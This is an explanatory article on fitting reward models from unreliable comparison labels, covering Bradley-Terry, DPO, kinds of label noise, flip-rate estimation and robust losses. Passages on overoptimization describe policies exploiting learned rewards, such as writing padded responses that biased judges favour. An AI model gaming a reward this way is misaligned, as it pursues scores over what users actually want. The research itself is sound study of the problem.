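# Learning a reward from unreliable labels: robust and pessimistic objectives, and when they fail

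## How a reward is learned from comparisons, and where wrong labels enter

A pretrained language model can continue a text in many styles, good and bad. To make it a useful assistant, developers train it further on judgements of its responses. Nobody has a formula for a good response, but people and other language models can judge which of two responses to a prompt is better. Two responses with such a label form a *preference pair*. Developers fit a *reward model* to many pairs to score any response, and then train the language model (the *policy*) to write responses that score well. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

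*ROPO* (2024), a paper on noise-robust training, cites studies estimating that 20 to 40 percent of comparison labels are wrong. The reward model fits the wrong labels along with the right ones, and the policy then moves toward the responses that score highest, even if wrong labels caused the high scores.

### From comparisons to a score

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied the procedure to deep neural networks before anyone used it on chatbots. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and took three to five seconds to say which clip was better. A network fitted to their answers then supplied the reward. The contractors judged less than 1% of the agent's interactions. Learning a reward is useful because a network can grade thousands of hours of play, which a person cannot do.

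Getting from "this one is better" to a number takes an assumption about how people choose. The canonical one, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. It gives the probability that a judge prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$, for a prompt $x$, as

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

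where $r$ is the reward and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Only the *reward gap*, the difference between the two scores, matters. At a gap of 0 the choice is a coin toss. At a gap of 1 the better response wins 73% of the time, at 2 it wins 88%, and at 4 it wins 98%. Chess ratings work the same way, as Christiano and colleagues point out: a difference in Elo points predicts how often one player beats the other. And as with chess ratings, the zero is arbitrary. Adding 10 to every score for a prompt changes no prediction.

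Fitting the reward model is then ordinary classification. Writing $y_w$ for the response that the label names as better and $y_l$ for the other, training minimizes the logistic loss, averaged over the data:

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

Suppose the reward model scores one response 4 points above the other. If the label matches this ranking, the loss is 0.02 and the pair hardly affects training. If the label reverses it, the loss is 4.02 and the gradient on the reward gap is about 55 times as large. One wrong label on an easy pair can therefore offset dozens of right ones, and the loss has no upper bound to limit the damage.

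### From a score to a policy

With the reward model in hand, developers train the policy to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

averaged over prompts. Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the *reference policy*, the language model as it stood before this stage, and the KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy $\pi$ has moved from it. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of moving. The penalty is there partly to preserve variety in the responses, and partly because the reward model has only seen responses like those of the reference policy and may be badly off elsewhere.

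Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the separate reward model is dispensable. Their argument starts from the known solution of the objective above:

$$\pi(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The best policy takes the reference policy and raises the odds of each response according to its reward. The factor $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. It is a sum over every possible response, which is far too expensive to compute. But solve the equation for the reward instead:

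$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The term that depends only on the prompt cancels when we subtract one response's reward from another's, and the Bradley-Terry model depends only on this difference. Substituting the first term, $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, for $r$ in the logistic loss gives a loss on the policy itself. This is DPO, and the substituted term is its *implicit reward*, which is higher the more training has raised a response's probability.

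The update weights pairs as before, giving the most weight to those that the implicit reward orders against the label. This helps when the label is right, but a wrong label directly trains the policy toward the wrong response, with no separate reward model to inspect first.

*Best-of-n* sampling is a much cruder way to use a reward model and needs no further training. The policy generates $n$ responses, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. The KL divergence from the original policy is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is only about 6 for a thousand samples and about 10 for 60,000.

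Either way, the policy is optimizing a score that only approximates what people want. *Overoptimization* occurs when the learned reward keeps rising while the true reward falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements of it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its score, the *gold reward*, as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 pairs labelled by this model. Under best-of-n, the gold reward followed the curve $d(\alpha - \beta d)$, which rises, peaks and then falls. Here $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, and $\beta$ is a fitted constant unrelated to the KL penalty. They chose that curve using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it continued to fit up to $n = 60{,}000$.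 *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports a similar curve for DPO and its relatives, using GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold reward.

None of the labels in the experiment by Gao and colleagues were wrong, because the response with the higher gold reward won every comparison. A limited model and limited data are therefore enough to produce overoptimization, even without label errors. Their paper also considers a learned reward that equals the true reward plus independent Gaussian noise. Selecting strongly for a high learned reward would then partly select for noise, but the true reward would still rise on average, only more slowly than the learned one. For the true reward to fall, the errors must be something other than independent Gaussian noise.

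### Four kinds of label error

A judge who follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly will still pick the worse response 27% of the time at a gap of 1. The logistic loss expects this, and enough data will average it out. The harder cases are those in which labels depart from the model. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, and Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, describe these in two stages: the judge forms a preference according to Bradley-Terry, and then something flips the label with probability $\varepsilon$. With $\Delta$ for the true reward gap, the chance that the recorded label favours the first response becomes

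$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(\Delta) + \varepsilon\,\sigma(-\Delta)$$

and the kinds of error differ in what $\varepsilon$ depends on.

Chowdhury and colleagues take the simplest case, uniform random flips, in which $\varepsilon$ is a single number, the *flip rate*. An annotator whose finger slips on one pair in ten, whatever the pair, makes errors of this kind. Researchers also like this kind of noise because it is easy to simulate. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) mislabelled 25% of their pairs to imitate the disagreement among human annotators. Christiano and colleagues (2017) had already allowed for such errors by assuming a 10% chance that the human answers at random, which gives a flip rate of 5% because half of all random answers are right. They did this because the chance of error in the plain Bradley-Terry model falls towards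 zero as the gap in reward grows, while people still make careless mistakes when the gap is large.

In a second kind of noise, the flip rate depends on which of the two responses is truly better. Position bias is a common example, since a judge that favours the first response makes more mistakes when the second is better. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini favoured the response shown first in 21 of 29 questions. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked the second response more than 60% of the time, although the order was random.

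Errors whose rate depends on whether the first or second response is better may be less of a problem than they look. In *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove that, for fitting a reward, such errors are equivalent to uniform flips at the average rate. If the first response is better in 80% of pairs, and the judge never errs on those but errs on half of the rest, the result is the same as a uniform flip rate of 10%. The proof works by shuffling the order of each pair, which can change only the sign of the reward gap.

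Shuffling does not help with their own motivating example, though, which is an annotator who always prefers GPT-4's response to GPT-3.5's regardless of quality. The averaging works only if a response's slot is unrelated to its text. If the first slot always holds GPT-4's response, the errors favor GPT-4's way of writing, whatever order the pairs come in. This is an error of the fourth kind, described below.

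Third, flips may be more likely when the reward gap is small. Two nearly equal summaries are easier to confuse than a good summary and a page of gibberish. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, model this by dividing the gap $\Delta$ by a number $\omega$, so that the better response wins with probability $\sigma(\Delta/\omega)$ and a larger $\omega$ moves this probability closer to 1/2. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) describes an experiment that flips labels directly. A trained reward model scores both responses in each pair, and pairs with closer scores get higher flip rates, scaled to average 20% or 40%.

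The formulas give the following chances that a label names the worse response:

| True reward gap | Bradley-Terry alone | With 10% uniform flips | With ω = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 27% | 32% | 38% |
| 2 | 12% | 20% | 27% |
| 4 | 2% | 11% | 12% |

At a gap of 4 the last two columns are nearly the same, so someone who checks only easy pairs could not tell these errors apart, even though their consequences differ. A reward model that fits the $\omega$ labels perfectly has learned the true reward divided by $\omega$. Every response keeps its rank, and halving all rewards has the same effect on the policy as doubling the KL penalty, so a developer can undo it by lowering $\beta$. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, reach a compatible result in a stylized model with normally distributed rewards. In that model, the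 achievable gain grows like the square root of either the KL divergence allowed or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Noise of this kind changes the constant factor but not the form of the law.

In the fourth kind, the flip depends on the content of the responses. AI judges tend to prefer longer responses even when the extra text is irrelevant or repetitive, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) also identifies biases from sentiment and toward a judge's own outputs. The kinds overlap in practice. For example, position bias is strongest when the responses are close in quality (*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, 2026).

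Xu and colleagues estimate a separate $\varepsilon$ for every pair from the length of the responses, their perplexity (how improbable the text is under a language model, a rough guide to how hard it is to read), and the implicit reward. They reason that long or difficult text tires annotators. But all their features stay the same when the two responses are swapped. For length, they use the average of the two and the size of the difference, not which response is longer. The model can therefore represent annotators making more mistakes on long pairs, but not annotators favouring the longer response. That bias is much more dangerous than the extra mistakes, because a policy can exploit it by writing more.

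Bias of that sort is a *systematic error*. If judges wrongly prefer padded answers to concise ones more often than not, then ten times as many labels will only make the reward model surer that padding is good. (Not every disagreement is an error of any kind. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, traced most disagreement between annotators to vague tasks and to matters of style, on which people may simply want different things.)

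### Variable labels and missing data

A reward model can be unsure about a pair for two unrelated reasons. Perhaps judges split on it. Or perhaps the training data hold nothing like it. Statisticians call the first *aleatoric* uncertainty and the second *epistemic*. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for measuring uncertainty in reward models, sets out the standard decomposition. For a label $Y$ on a pair $X$, and a reward model whose parameters $\theta$ the data only partly determine,

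$$\mathrm{Var}[Y\mid X] = \mathrm{Var}_\theta\big(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X,\theta]\big) + \mathbb{E}_\theta\big(\mathrm{Var}[Y\mid X,\theta]\big)$$

The first term measures ignorance, meaning how much the predictions vary among reward models that fit the data about equally well. The second measures the randomness that would remain if the reward were known exactly. If a thousand judges split 500 to 500 over two poems, the second term is large and the first is almost zero. With a single label on a question about Estonian tax law, the first term may well be the large one.

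The Bradley-Terry model treats the reward as a fixed number and all the randomness as coming from the labelling, so the reward is uncertain only because data are limited. Some researchers instead let the reward itself vary. In *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (2024), each model outputs a distribution of scores. The spread of that distribution measures the randomness in labelling, and disagreement among several such models measures the uncertainty due to limited data.

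More data reduces epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty, and neither captures systematic error. If judges consistently favor padded responses and there are many labels, the labels agree with one another and both uncertainties are small, even though the learned reward is wrong.

### Two meanings of "conservative"

The word "conservative" is used for a remedy to each of these uncertainties, which causes some confusion. Chowdhury and colleagues use it for a loss that treats each *label* as right with probability $1-\varepsilon$ instead of certainly right. This technique is better known as label smoothing, and its DPO version is called conservative DPO. It is applied while the reward is being fitted and concerns only the pairs in the data.

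Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, use the word to mean trusting the learned reward less. Their method lowers the scores of responses of a type that is rare in the data, so that the policy does not favor responses whose high scores rest on little evidence. Coste and colleagues mean much the same by "conservative optimization", which takes a low estimate from several reward models. This second idea is more clearly called pessimism. It applies when the policy is choosing among responses, many of which no annotator has seen.

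Robust and pessimistic objectives can't replace each other. A reward model trained on smoothed labels still gives a single best guess for the score of an unfamiliar response, and if that guess happens to be high, training will push the policy toward the response. Coste and colleagues used pessimism without a robust loss. In their noisy runs, they trained each reward model with the ordinary loss on data where a quarter of the labels were wrong, and were cautious only when combining the models' scores.

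## Estimating how many labels are wrong and what harm they do

Nobody can look up the right answer to a preference question, so researchers estimate the flip rate by comparing the labels with a second opinion from another annotator, an expert or a trained model. Second opinions also contain mistakes, and the methods treat close calls differently, so published estimates for the same dataset can differ by more than ten percentage points.

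### Agreement between annotators

The cheapest method is to have two people label the same pairs and count how often they agree. It is tempting to take the rate of disagreement as the error rate, but the arithmetic is different. Suppose each annotator picks the worse response with probability $e$, independently of the other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate is

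$$A = (1-e)^2 + e^2 = 1 - 2e(1-e), \qquad\text{hence}\qquad e = \frac{1-\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}$$

If two annotators agree on 75% of pairs, the share of wrong labels, $e$, is about 15%, not 25%. Disagreements contribute 12.5%, because only one of the two labels is wrong in each. The remaining 2% or so comes from pairs that both annotators got wrong.

This assumes that all pairs are equally hard. Suppose instead that the annotators never err on half of the pairs and toss a coin on the other half. They still agree 75% of the time, but now 25% of the labels are wrong. In general, let $e$ vary from pair to pair without ever exceeding 1/2, and write $u = 1-2e$. The agreement rate fixes the average of $u^2$ at $2A-1$. Because $u$ lies between 0 and 1, its average must lie between $2A-1$ and $\sqrt{2A-1}$. The average error therefore lies between the formula's answer and the plain disagreement rate:

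| Agreement | Error if all pairs are equally hard | Error if pairs are either trivial or coin tosses |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 10% |
| 80% | 11% | 20% |
| 75% | 15% | 25% |
| 70% | 18% | 30% |
| 60% | 28% | 40% |

*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) gives a much-quoted estimate that 19 to 37% of crowd workers' labels are wrong on MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions for testing chatbots. It cites *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), but the annotators there were 58 people, mostly graduate students, whom that paper counts as experts. Pairs of them agreed on 81% of votes when ties were left out, and on 63% when a tie was a third possible answer. The 19 to 37% range evidently comes from subtracting these figures from 100, so it is a rate of disagreement, not of error. Agreement of 81%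 implies an error rate of 11 to 19% per label. The 63% cannot be converted in the same way, because there are three possible answers and people can disagree merely about whether to call a tie.

In the same study, agreement between GPT-4 and the human annotators rose from 70% when the two chatbots were evenly matched to nearly 100% when one was far better. If people had flipped 10% of their labels on every kind of pair, even a perfect judge could not have agreed with them more than 90% of the time. Most of these errors must therefore occur when the responses are similar in quality, and the ordinary logistic loss already allows for such errors.

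When two annotators have different error rates $e_1$ and $e_2$, the formula becomes

$$2A_{12} - 1 = (1-2e_1)(1-2e_2)$$

and one agreement rate cannot determine both. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, quote an agreement of about 63% between researchers at Anthropic and their crowd workers. If the researchers were always right, the crowd workers erred 37% of the time. If both groups were equally good, each erred about 25% of the time.

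A third annotator removes the ambiguity. Annotator 1's error rate $e_1$ then satisfies $(1-2e_1)^2 = c_{12}c_{13}/c_{23}$, where $c_{ij} = 2A_{ij}-1$. If annotators 1 and 2 agree on 75% of pairs, 1 and 3 on 80%, and 2 and 3 on 70%, the error rates of annotators 1, 2 and 3 are 7%, 21% and 15%. Few preference datasets have enough labels per pair for this, but MultiPref has four annotations for each comparison. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses MultiPref to measure how strong a preference is.

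All of this depends on annotators making mistakes independently. The MT-Bench study also took 23 chatbot answers containing a numbered list and padded each with a reworded copy of its own list. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5, two models then used as judges, each preferred the padded version in 21 cases, so they made the same mistake in at least 19. Yet on ordinary chatbot conversations they agreed on 96% of the votes that neither called a tie, which the formula converts to an error rate of 2%. Agreement measures how often annotators stray from their common view, which can itself be wrong. If annotators share a mistaken view on 20% of pairs, and each also slips at random 10% of the time, they agree on 82% of pairs. The formula then gives an error rate of 10%, but 26% of the labels are wrong.

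Differences of taste push the estimate the other way, because two people who want different things can disagree without either being mistaken. In *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined pairs on which three annotators had low agreement. They attributed 28% of the cases to subjective questions, 29% to different criteria and 37% to different thresholds for the same criterion, so few of the disagreements were left to explain as simple mistakes. The MT-Bench annotators, however, were willing to change their choice in 34% of cases after seeing a contrary judgment from GPT-4. Some had presumably made a mistake, and some may just have deferred to GPT-4.

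### Relabelling by experts

A more laborious method is to have careful people relabel a sample and count how many labels they reverse. Yeh and colleagues got their data this way, using 160 pairs from Anthropic's HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which crowd workers compared chatbot replies for helpfulness or harmlessness. Three members of their lab relabelled every pair, and a majority vote decided each new label. They could also answer that both replies were good or both were bad.

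The majority reversed the original label on 25% of the pairs, with a margin of error of about 7 points because there were only 160 pairs. On another 25%, the majority found both replies bad. The original annotators had to pick one even in these cases, perhaps at random. If we keep only the pairs on which the experts chose a winner, the share of reversed labels rises to at least a third.

Experts are also less reliable than the word suggests. The three relabellers reached a Fleiss's kappa of 0.46, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In *PRBench* (2025), pairs of experts checked whether AI responses to high-stakes professional questions met the criteria of a rubric, and their kappa was only 0.589. (When two answers are equally common, kappa equals $2A-1$, so this would mean an error of about 12% per expert. Grading against a rubric is a different task from comparing responses,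 but there is no obvious reason why comparing should be easier.)

A known expert error can be taken out of the estimate. If experts err at rate $r$, independently of the original annotators, and contradict a share $d$ of the labels, then

$$\varepsilon = \frac{d-r}{1-2r}$$

If one expert with a 12% error rate disagrees with 25% of the labels, the estimated flip rate is 17%. The majority vote of three such experts is wrong only about 4% of the time, so if it disagreed with 25% of the labels, the estimate would be 23%. This correction for expert error fails if experts and crowd workers make the same mistakes. For example, if both prefer padded responses, relabelling will not expose the labels that wrongly favour them.

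In simulated robotics, a program computes the true reward, so researchers can check human labels against it. Yang, Hsu and colleagues did this in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) for two public sets of human preferences about a robot manipulating a pen. The labels contradicted the reward in 60% of pairs in one set and 55% in the other. Random mistakes cannot explain this, because even annotators who tossed coins would be right half the time. More likely, people judged the clips by something other than the programmed reward.

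Yang and colleagues treat the contradictions as noise and consider them the main limit on their method's performance. To support this, they flipped increasing shares of the labels for a simulated four-legged robot, and performance dropped as the share neared 50%. Their results on the pen task don't fit this explanation well. Training on the labels that were 55% "wrong" gave a policy that scored 89, against 75 for an earlier method, but a policy that really learned from mostly reversed labels should do badly. Their training on this task also included a term for imitating the recorded behaviour, which may explain the score.

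### Votes of trained models

Models can check every label in a dataset with little effort. Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, varying only the order of the training data, and averaged the ten reward gaps for each pair of responses. The average gap was negative for about 25% of the training pairs, meaning that the models on average gave the rejected response a higher reward than the preferred one, despite having been trained on the opposite label.

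To check whether such votes find real errors, they had GPT-4 label a separate validation set and sorted its pairs by the models' average gap. GPT-4 agreed with the original annotators on 95.6% of the 500 pairs that the models scored most strongly in line with the label, 54.4% of the pairs with a gap near zero, and 16.4% of the 500 pairs scored most strongly against the label. If GPT-4 is right, the labels in that last group are mostly wrong. But a pair with a slightly negative gap is close to a coin toss, so it makes little sense to count it as a wrong label.

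*RLTHF* (2025) tests whether a model can identify wrong labels by reversing every label the model disagreed with, then training one policy with DPO on the original labels and another on the changed set. In HH-RLHF, where this reversed 25% of the labels, the win rate against the initial policy rose from 51.0% to 55.7%, so the model was right more often than wrong when it disagreed with a label. On a dataset of Reddit summaries, where the model disagreed with 20% of the labels, the gain was only 0.8 points, which is too small to show much.

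The highest estimate for HH-RLHF, 39%, comes from Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*. They ran Cleanlab, a software library that flags labels a classifier finds implausible, on five datasets:

| Dataset | Samples | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| SHP | 355,456 | 47.8% |
| HH-RLHF | 321,600 | 39.0% |
| UltraFeedback | 97,816 | 6.1% |
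| HelpSteer | 28,264 | 3.6% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 118,251 | 1.4% |

Cleanlab can flag correct labels in comparison data, so the 39% for HH-RLHF doesn't estimate its flip rate or show that it has ten times as many wrong labels as HelpSteer. Pan and colleagues score responses one at a time. HH-RLHF has only about 161,000 training pairs, half the number of samples in the table, so apparently each response was entered separately, labelled good if it had won its comparison and bad if it had lost. But a good response can lose to a better one. A classifier that sees only the losing response will give the label "bad" a low probability, and Cleanlab will flag it even though nobody made a mistake. The two datasets with very high rates both consist of comparisons, while the other three contain ratings of single responses.

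Adding more models to the vote does not correct a bias that most annotators share. If most annotators prefer padded answers, all the models learn that preference and flag the few labels that correctly favour a concise answer. Voting can also miss wrong labels, because a model trained for long enough memorizes them. Voting and relabelling both give an estimate of 25%, but this is partly a coincidence, since the two methods handle close calls and worthless pairs differently. For HH-RLHF, a quarter is a fair estimate of how many labels a careful person would reverse. The share of careless flips on easy pairs is probably a good deal lower.

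### What happens if nobody does anything

Gao, Alon and Metzler measured the damage by adding noise themselves. Their models were small even for 2024, so the experiment is now mostly of historical interest, but few others vary the flip rate so systematically. The policy was a T5-Large with 770 million parameters, and a T5-XXL with 11 billion supplied the gold reward. They worked on two tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and answering as a helpful assistant. For each prompt the policy wrote eight responses, which they grouped into four pairs and labelled by gold reward. Then they corrupted the labels in one of three ways:

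- Random noise means uniform flips.
- Stochastic noise is the kind that Im and Li model with $\omega$, which falls mostly on close pairs.
- Gaussian noise adds an independent random error to the gold reward of each response before comparing them.

They tuned each type to produce flip rates from 5% to 50%, trained the policy with DPO, and counted how often its responses got a higher gold reward than the starting model's.

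Below a flip rate of 30%, each additional 10 percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, another 10 points of noise lowered it by 20 to 30 points. At 45%, training still helped, with a win rate above one half. At 50%, the labels carried no information, and training made the policy slightly worse than no training.

The better response's lead over the worse one explains this curve. With a flip rate of $\varepsilon$, the better response wins $1-\varepsilon$ of its comparisons and loses $\varepsilon$, a lead of $1-2\varepsilon$. The lead is 80 percentage points at a flip rate of 10%, 60 at 20%, 20 at 40%, and zero at 50%. Going from 10% to 20% therefore removes a quarter of the lead, while going from 40% to 50% removes all of it. The number of labels needed to detect a lead grows with the inverse square of its size, so a dataset with 40% flips needs nine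 times as many pairs as one with 20%.

Gao, Alon and Metzler found that the three types of noise did about the same harm at equal flip rates, and concluded that the type of noise doesn't matter, only the rate. That conclusion would be false for errors that favour a certain kind of response, which they did not test. Under all three types they tested, the better response in every pair is still more likely to be labelled as preferred, so the errors average out with more data.

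They also tried the two standard ways of keeping a model from fitting its data too closely. One was a stronger KL penalty, through a higher $\beta$ in DPO. This generally failed to help, and on the summaries it sometimes hurt. The other was more dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, and this clearly made things worse. Neither result is surprising, because both methods hold the policy back from right labels as much as from wrong ones. (Removing low-confidence pairs did help against stochastic and Gaussian noise, though not against random flips.)

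### Why some data tolerate many wrong labels

A flip rate of 30% can be harmless for one dataset and harmful for another. Im and Li prove a theorem about when each happens, for DPO and several related losses on a simple kind of preference data. Each prompt is a statement, and the model must prefer one of two fixed answers, each of which is right for half of the statements.

The language model turns each statement into an embedding, a vector of $d$ numbers. The theorem assumes that these vectors all have the same length and form two clusters on a sphere, one for each right answer. A parameter $\gamma$ measures how tight the clusters are, and an angle measures how far apart their centres are. In embeddings from Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, the lengths varied by less than 1%.

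Now flip each of the $N$ labels with probability $\varepsilon$, and train for a limited number of steps. If the clusters are far enough apart and

$$\varepsilon \;\le\; \frac12 - O\!\left(\frac{2+\gamma}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}}\right)$$

then with high probability the share of new statements on which the model prefers the wrong answer is at most

$$c\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{d\gamma^2}{5(2+\gamma)}\right)$$

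for some constant $c$. The flip rate does not appear in this second expression. Up to the threshold, the guarantee is as good with noisy labels as with clean ones.

Early training separates the statements roughly along the line between the average embedding of those labelled one way and the average of those labelled the other. Randomly flipping a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels mixes the two groups, which multiplies the distance between the averages by $1-2\varepsilon$ but leaves the direction of the line unchanged. With enough data the direction is still clear, and if the clusters are tight and far apart, almost every new statement falls on the correct side even when the direction is slightly off. If the clusters overlap, a small error in direction misplaces many statements.

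As $N$ grows, the threshold approaches 1/2 at a rate that depends on $\gamma$ through the factor $(2+\gamma)/\gamma$, which is 2 for tight clusters with $\gamma = 2$ and 17 for loose ones with $\gamma = 1/8$. The number of labels needed grows at least as fast as $1/\big(\gamma^2(1-2\varepsilon)^2\big)$, up to logarithmic factors. This formula can't be used to compute the threshold for a real dataset, because the $O$ hides an unknown constant. The theorem also shows that near $\varepsilon = 1/2$, the expected error rises almost linearly to 1/2.

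Im and Li checked this by training all the parameters of Llama-3.1-8B on statements that express or reject a behaviour. The average embeddings of the expressing and rejecting statements were 18.3 apart for "willingness to make acausal trades" and 5.1 apart for "desire to remove safety precautions". They flipped 0 to 50% of the labels in steps of 5 points, trained with three different losses, and averaged ten runs. Accuracy on acausal trades held up to a much higher flip rate than accuracy on safety precautions, which began to fall almost linearly at a low flip rate.

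Separation depends on the model as well as the data. For the safety behaviour, it was 3.3 in the smaller Llama-3.2-3B and 7.2 in the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B. Flipped labels harmed the smaller model most and the instruction-tuned model least. Whether a given set of labels needs treatment may therefore depend on the model.

Choosing between two fixed answers is far easier than ranking two long responses, and pairs sampled from one policy, like those of Gao, Alon and Metzler, are probably much less separated. Im and Li's theorem also assumes a limited number of training steps, so it doesn't cover a model that trains until it has memorized the flips. They expect the result to hold when the flip rate differs between samples, with the average rate in place of $\varepsilon$, but that can only be true if the differences are unrelated to the embeddings. Flips that concentrate on one kind of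 text shift the average embeddings sideways, which makes the direction of the line wrong however many labels there are.

### Deciding whether the labels need treatment

These results suggest having three careful people relabel about 300 randomly chosen pairs, without seeing the original labels and with the option of calling a pair a tie. This estimates the rate of reversals to within about 5 percentage points.

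The first thing to check is which responses the wrong labels favour. If they tend to favour longer responses or one model's style, the errors should be addressed even at a low flip rate, and correcting for random flips won't fix them.

If there is no such lean and the rate of reversals is above roughly 30%, the labels need treatment. Gao, Alon and Metzler found that the decline began to steepen around that rate, though the exact point will vary with the model and the amount of data. The flip rate used in a corrected loss should be estimated only from pairs on which all three relabellers saw a clear difference. The other reversals are mostly close calls, and correcting for them would count the same randomness twice.

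If fewer than 30% of the labels are wrong, one extra training run can show whether the errors are doing harm. A second reward model is trained with another 10% of the training labels flipped at random, and the two models are compared on held-out pairs with their original labels. If 20% of the training labels were already wrong, the extra flips raise the rate to 26%. Random errors in the held-out labels shrink the difference between the models but do not reverse it. For example, if 20% of the held-out labels are flipped, a true loss of 5 points in accuracy is measured as 3. If the second model is about as accurate as the first, random flips at this level do little harm and the ordinary loss is adequate. If it is clearly worse, the flips already in the data are probably doing harm as well, and a robust loss or a round of relabelling is worthwhile.

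## Changing the loss when the flip rate is known

Suppose a relabelled sample shows that annotators flip one label in five at random. The developer doesn't know which of the remaining labels are wrong, but can work out from the flip rate alone how the flips distort the reward, and can change the loss to allow for this. Three modified losses do so in different ways. Two of them target the true reward gap. The third and simplest, label smoothing, targets a gap further from the true one than the ordinary loss does, but it sometimes helps.

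### Deriving the three losses

For each labelled pair, let $g$ be the model's current reward for the response labelled better minus its reward for the other, and let $\ell(g) = -\log\sigma(g)$ be the ordinary loss. In DPO, $g$ is the difference between the two implicit rewards, so everything below applies to both DPO and separate reward models.

One option is to predict the labels as they are, flips included. The negative logarithm of the chance of seeing the recorded label is the *noisy likelihood* loss:

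$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{noisy}}(g) = -\log\big[(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(g) + \varepsilon\,\sigma(-g)\big]$$

This is ordinary maximum likelihood with the flips written into the model of the data.

The *smoothed loss* takes the average outside the logarithm:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{smooth}}(g) = (1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(g) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-g)$$

Mitchell, one of the inventors of DPO, proposed the smoothed loss for DPO in a 2023 note and called it conservative DPO (cDPO). Chowdhury and colleagues derive it from the noisy likelihood. The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms, so the smoothed loss is an upper bound on the noisy likelihood loss, but the two losses have their minima in different places.

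The *corrected loss* comes from ordinary classification. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, looked for a loss $\tilde\ell$ that, averaged over the random flips, equals the ordinary loss on the clean label, whatever the gap. The clean label can point either way, which gives two equations:

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\tilde\ell(g) + \varepsilon\,\tilde\ell(-g) = \ell(g)$$
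$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\tilde\ell(-g) + \varepsilon\,\tilde\ell(g) = \ell(-g)$$

Multiplying the first by $1-\varepsilon$ and the second by $\varepsilon$, then subtracting, leaves

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{corr}}(g) = \tilde\ell(g) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(g) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-g)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

Natarajan and Chowdhury were among those who applied this loss to DPO in 2024, as robust DPO (rDPO). The same algebra can correct noisy rewards while a policy trains. The original version allows a different flip rate for each class, but this is rarely necessary for preference data, because shuffling the order of the responses makes the two rates equal. The correction also works for other losses, though Natarajan and colleagues point out that it keeps the logistic loss convex but not the hinge loss. SLiC, a relative of DPO, is based on the hinge loss.

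Apart from a constant factor, the smoothed and corrected losses differ only in the sign of the second term, and papers sometimes mix them up. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) prints the smoothed loss, with a plus sign, but calls it rDPO. *One Goal, Many Challenges* (2025) prints rDPO correctly, with a minus sign. *Inducing Robustness in a 2-dimensional Direct Preference Optimisation Paradigm* (Shashidhar, Ritik and colleagues, 2025) extends the correction to responses scored sentence by sentence, but the two terms of its printed formula are identical, so the formula reduces to the uncorrected loss. It is therefore worth checking the formula before comparing published results for "rDPO".

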